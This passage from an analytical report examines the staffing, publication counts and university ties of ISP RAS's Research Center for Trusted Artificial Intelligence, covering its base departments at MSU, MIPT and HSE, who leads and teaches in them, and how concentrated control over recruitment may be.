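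In 2025, Math-Net.Ru listed 162 persons, 293 authors and 548 publications for the Centre, without explaining how a "person" differs from an "author". The totals may include everyone at ISP RAS, because the site lists the whole institute as a division of the Centre. The institute also has its own entry, and if the totals there are similar, the Centre's figures almost certainly cover the whole institute.

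Math-Net.Ru's count of 548 publications also fits the whole institute better than the four-year-old Centre. The directory mostly covers Russian journals, and it includes the institute's own *Proceedings*, while much of the Centre's best work goes to international conferences. Padaryan put the Centre's output at more than 70 papers by the start of 2025, but that counts only work on trusted AI in leading conferences and journals, so it doesn't rule out the higher figure.

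The institute's website doesn't make clear whether the Centre has its own payroll. In April 2025 the site's menu listed the Centre under "Structure", along with the research departments but also the academic council and the dissertation council, which are committees.

Student numbers don't show how many people work at the Centre either. The 2024 catalogue reports more than 200 students and 50 postgraduates working on projects across the whole institute, not just the Centre. Antsiferova's 24 students may include people who have never had a contract with the Centre.

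The Centre has at least nine people. Six researchers name it on the papers from 2024 to 2026 described above: Antsiferova, Vatolin, Gushchin, Lukyanov, Drobyshevskiy and Makarov. The other three are Avetisyan, Turdakov and Gasnikov. The real number must be higher, because the developers of the platform and of the secured frameworks rarely appear by name. A few dozen people, many of them part-time or students, would best fit the evidence, but this is a guess that a staffing table or grant report from ISP RAS could easily prove wrong.

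## Ties to university departments

Avetisyan heads three university departments of system programming, at MSU, MIPT and HSE. Many of the students and young researchers who work for the Centre probably come from these departments. The departments at MIPT and HSE are base departments, which a university runs together with an outside institute. The one at MSU is an ordinary department with close links to ISP RAS. The universities' agreements seem to be with ISP RAS, and there is no sign that the Centre has any of its own.

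### How a base department works

A base department (in Russian, *bazovaya kafedra*) belongs to a university, which admits the students and awards the degrees. An outside institute provides most of the teachers and the research projects. The teachers typically have their main job at the institute and a part-time contract with the university. Students start with general courses at the university and then spend more time at the institute, where a researcher supervises their thesis. By the time they graduate, the institute has seen several years of their work and can offer the best of them a job or a postgraduate place.

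MIPT is the university best known for this model. According to ISP RAS's undated page *The Department of system programming of MIPT*, the tradition of involving students in a base institute's research dates back to MIPT's founders. Students join the institute's departments and laboratories, where they work on state grants and on contracts with Russian and foreign companies. Many have several publications by the end of their master's degree. The department's recruitment slides from February 2024, *Кафедра системного программирования ИСП РАН* ("The ISP RAS Department of System Programming"), advertise stipends and the chance to write a thesis on a real industry project. The department's lecturers teach in person at ISP RAS.

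An ordinary university department has its own staff and can work with several institutes or none. In a joint laboratory, two organisations share a research project but don't teach a degree. According to the March 2023 version of the MIPT slides, ISP RAS had laboratories with Samsung and Huawei, and these were probably joint laboratories of this kind.

Students of a base department can end up working outside its institute, and ISP RAS shares its MIPT students with at least one large employer. More than half of the 2024 slides advertise a "Moscow Research Centre", whose laboratories work on operating systems, compilers and processors. The slides don't name its owner, but it is probably a Huawei centre, because its projects use OpenHarmony and ArkTS, an operating system and a programming language that Huawei developed.

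### The three departments

| University | Founded | Type | Students | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSU | 1970 | Ordinary department | More than 100 (2023) | M. R. Shura-Bura, Ivannikov, Avetisyan |
| MIPT | 1995 | Base department | 80, plus 4 postgraduates (2024) | Ivannikov, Avetisyan |
| HSE | 2015 | Base department | About 30 (2015–16) | Ivannikov (as announced), Avetisyan |

The student figures are totals, not yearly intakes, and the HSE figure is more than a decade old. They add up to about 210, close to the "more than 200" students that the institute reported working on its projects in 2024.

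The MSU department is 24 years older than ISP RAS, so it can't have begun as a base department of the institute. *Кафедра системного программирования факультета ВМК МГУ*, the department's slide deck from March 2023, dates it to 1970, when MSU set up its Faculty of Computational Mathematics and Cybernetics. The department has more than 20 staff, who work at two Academy institutes, ISP RAS and the Keldysh Institute of Applied Mathematics. ISP RAS's *The Department of system programming of CMC MSU* lists a third partner, the Dorodnicyn Computing Centre.

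MSU students join the department in their third year and choose among five research seminars. ISP RAS researchers appear to lead four of them, and the fifth works on a parallel programming system from the Keldysh Institute. Applicants must send a CV or a letter of at least 1,200 characters, along with their average grade and preferred line of research.

The evidence for the tie to MIPT is clear enough, though it comes from ISP RAS rather than the university. ISP RAS writes that the department was created "on the base of" the institute and calls itself the "base institute". The department recruits from two of MIPT's schools. Between March 2023 and February 2024, it grew from 60 students to 80 while its staff stayed at 16, raising the number of students per staff member from 3.75 to 5.

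HSE University usually translates *bazovaya kafedra* as "joint department" on its English pages. Its *Faculty of Computer Science Opening Joint Department with the Russian Academy*, an announcement from September 2015, reports that more than 15 software engineering students had begun studying in ISP RAS's divisions a year earlier, and that the number was doubling. The faculty's dean, Ivan Arzhantsev, said the new department would formalise and expand this cooperation. The department teaches both at HSE and at the institute. According to HSE's *About the Department*, it covers the system programming track of one bachelor's programme and a whole master's programme in system programming.

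### From Ivannikov to Avetisyan

The institute's director already headed university departments before Avetisyan took the post. Viktor Ivannikov, the founding director, took over the MSU department in 1994, the year ISP RAS opened. He also headed the MIPT department, and HSE announced him as the first head of its new department.

The director of ISP RAS does not automatically head its affiliated university departments. Avetisyan became director in 2015, according to his MSU biography, but took over the MSU department only on 1 September 2017. Ivannikov had headed it until 2016, the year he died, so for about a year the institute and at least one of its affiliated departments had different heads. HSE also apparently chose Ivannikov for its department when he was no longer director, since its announcement calls him the institute's "first director".

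The dates of the other two handovers are less certain. HSE University's *Arutyun Avetisyan* gives 2017 as the year he started at the university, which would fit a handover after Ivannikov's death. But HSE's start dates are unreliable, because it lists Turdakov as joining in 2024 and also lists courses he taught from 2021. At MIPT, Avetisyan was certainly head by March 2023 and probably well before, since ISP RAS's *Contacts*, whose newest news item is from August 2019, already lists him. CMC MSU's *Department of System Programming*, the faculty's English page, is outdated and still lists Ivannikov as head.

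ISP RAS has listed Lyudmila Korukhova as deputy head of the MSU department. Its contact page for the department gives a university email address for her and an institute address for Avetisyan. Since Avetisyan holds so many posts, Korukhova may well have done much of the department's daily work, at least when ISP RAS wrote the page.

### Who from the Centre teaches

Turdakov has the clearest teaching role in AI. He and Avetisyan lead the MSU seminar on data analysis and artificial intelligence, and he alone leads another on data management and information systems. He was also a visiting lecturer in the joint department at HSE. HSE University's *Denis Y. Turdakov* lists one course, Mathematical Methods of Text Processing, which he taught to fourth-year students every academic year from 2021–22 to 2023–24. These posts explain why he lists both universities as affiliations; he does not list MIPT.

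Avetisyan teaches at all three universities, mostly his older subjects, including compilers at MSU and parallel programming at MIPT and HSE. He also shares HSE's mentoring seminars with Alexander Petrenko, a division head at ISP RAS. Padaryan, who presented the Centre's plans in 2025, teaches computer architecture and assembly language to first-year students at MSU. None of these courses is about AI, but they let the institute's senior people meet strong programmers early.

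Other members of the Centre who teach in the departments are harder to identify, because a university affiliation on a paper may belong to a postgraduate rather than a teacher. Antsiferova's students and her post at MSU's AI institute show that the Centre also draws on parts of the university outside Avetisyan's department.

### Courses and theses on trusted AI

Students in these departments learn about trusted AI mainly through research projects. Both the MSU and MIPT slides advertise student work on the Centre's secured versions of TensorFlow and PyTorch. The MIPT slides, from February 2024, list more than 60 accepted patches to the two frameworks and four partner companies for the Centre. A second, undated set of MSU slides lists more than 50 patches, so it probably dates from the previous year. According to that set, students can do this work through several seminars, not just the one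 on AI.

In 2022–23 one MSU student was working on attacks against neural networks that analyse text. This work resembles the tests for text classification that the Centre had by October 2024, though there is no documented connection between them. The seminars on data and AI also covered the interpretability of graph neural networks, on which Lukyanov and others publish under the Centre's name. MIPT also offers this topic. Other student projects, such as analysing medical images or labelling source code, involve AI but aren't obviously about trust.

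HSE seems to offer less. In December 2025, HSE University's *Tutors* listed seven teachers on the System Programming master's, all with posts in the joint department. They teach subjects such as computer networks, software verification and operating system kernels. None of the courses has AI in its title, and Turdakov is not on the list. The department has some link to AI research, since HSE University includes a 2024 working paper by Lukyanov, Perminov, Turdakov and others among its publications.

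Two other degrees have more relevant titles but no clear connection with the Centre. MIPT's master's specialisation "Trusted Artificial Intelligence" belongs to the information security department. OKB SAPR, a maker of data-protection tools, describes itself in its slides as that department's base organisation. MSU's computing faculty runs a master's programme called "Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity", which includes a course on attacks on AI systems. The programme's page includes a 2021 certificate from another Academy body, the Federal Research Center "Computer Science and Control". Avetisyan's department may contribute to the teaching, but it is unclear which department runs the programme.

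### Whose agreements are they?

The universities' formal ties are with ISP RAS. HSE names the institute as its partner in the joint department. In 2006 the heads of ISP RAS, MIPT and the MSU faculty set up a Scientific and Educational Centre for System Programming, which held weekly workshops at the institute for students from both universities. These arrangements all predate the Research Center for Trusted Artificial Intelligence by at least six years, so it can't have been an original party to any of them.

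A later agreement is possible, but the Centre has little need for one because, as part of the institute, it can recruit students under the existing arrangements. Its tasks include teaching, since Avetisyan's October 2024 slides include training materials and courses on how to use its tools, but the slides don't mention a university partner for this. An agreement signed in the Centre's own name would be evidence about its legal status as well as its teaching.

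### Veliky Novgorod, Orel and Yerevan

The 2023 slides for MIPT students describe Avetisyan's three laboratories as "external". Two are in Russia and one is in Yerevan. The institute presents them as part of its network, alongside the university departments, but does not explain who employs their staff or who funds them.

No available document shows any of the three laboratories doing AI work or contributing to the Centre. This is only weak evidence that they don't, because the institute's slides give little more than their locations. Program analysis, the institute's main specialty, is also useful for securing AI frameworks, so a laboratory could help the Centre without describing its work as AI.

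Yerevan has a university department of system programming too, at the Russian-Armenian University (RAU), but Avetisyan doesn't head it. RAU's *Department of System Programming* dates the department to 2002 and lists five heads, most recently Sevak Sargsyan, who took over in 2019. Avetisyan studied applied mathematics at Yerevan State University before he came to ISP RAS as a postgraduate in 1997. It is unclear whether the laboratory works with either university.

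### Recruits and control

The departments almost certainly help the institute recruit. People who can both analyse compilers and attack neural networks are rare, and training them from the third year is a sensible way to get them. HSE wrote in 2015 that its graduates regularly went on to work or do postgraduate study at ISP RAS. The institute runs its own postgraduate centre, and the MSU department lets students choose between postgraduate study at the university and at the Academy. Neither the universities nor the institute reports how many graduates stay, and no source gives the number who join the Centre.

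Avetisyan makes a similar case for the institute's Linux centre. In October 2024 he credited it with a growing community of more than 80 experts, which he presented as a solution to the staff shortage. So far there is less public evidence of such results for trusted AI.

The drawback is that a few people control teaching, hiring and the choice of research topics. Neither ISP RAS nor any of the universities raises this as a problem, so the concern is an inference from who holds which post. Turdakov is the clearest case. He works under Avetisyan at the institute and the Centre, and his HSE page from November 2024 lists Avetisyan as his supervisor there too. Avetisyan also runs the MSU department where they share a seminar. A disagreement about the Centre's research could therefore affect Turdakov's teaching.

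Students are in a similar but milder position. Someone could join Avetisyan's seminar at 20, write a thesis at ISP RAS, stay for a postgraduate degree and then take a job at the Centre without ever working under a different director. They would know the institute's tools very well, but might be slow to notice that a method borrowed from program analysis doesn't suit a trained model. The Centre would benefit from some recruits who learned machine learning elsewhere, and it has access to them through its partners at Skoltech and MSU's AI institute.

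The universities also limit Avetisyan's control. They award the degrees, and at HSE he reports to Arzhantsev. Students can choose the Keldysh Institute's seminar at MSU or leave for a company, and good programmers have plenty of offers. Avetisyan probably has the least control over students and the most over mid-career researchers whose teaching and research posts both depend on him.
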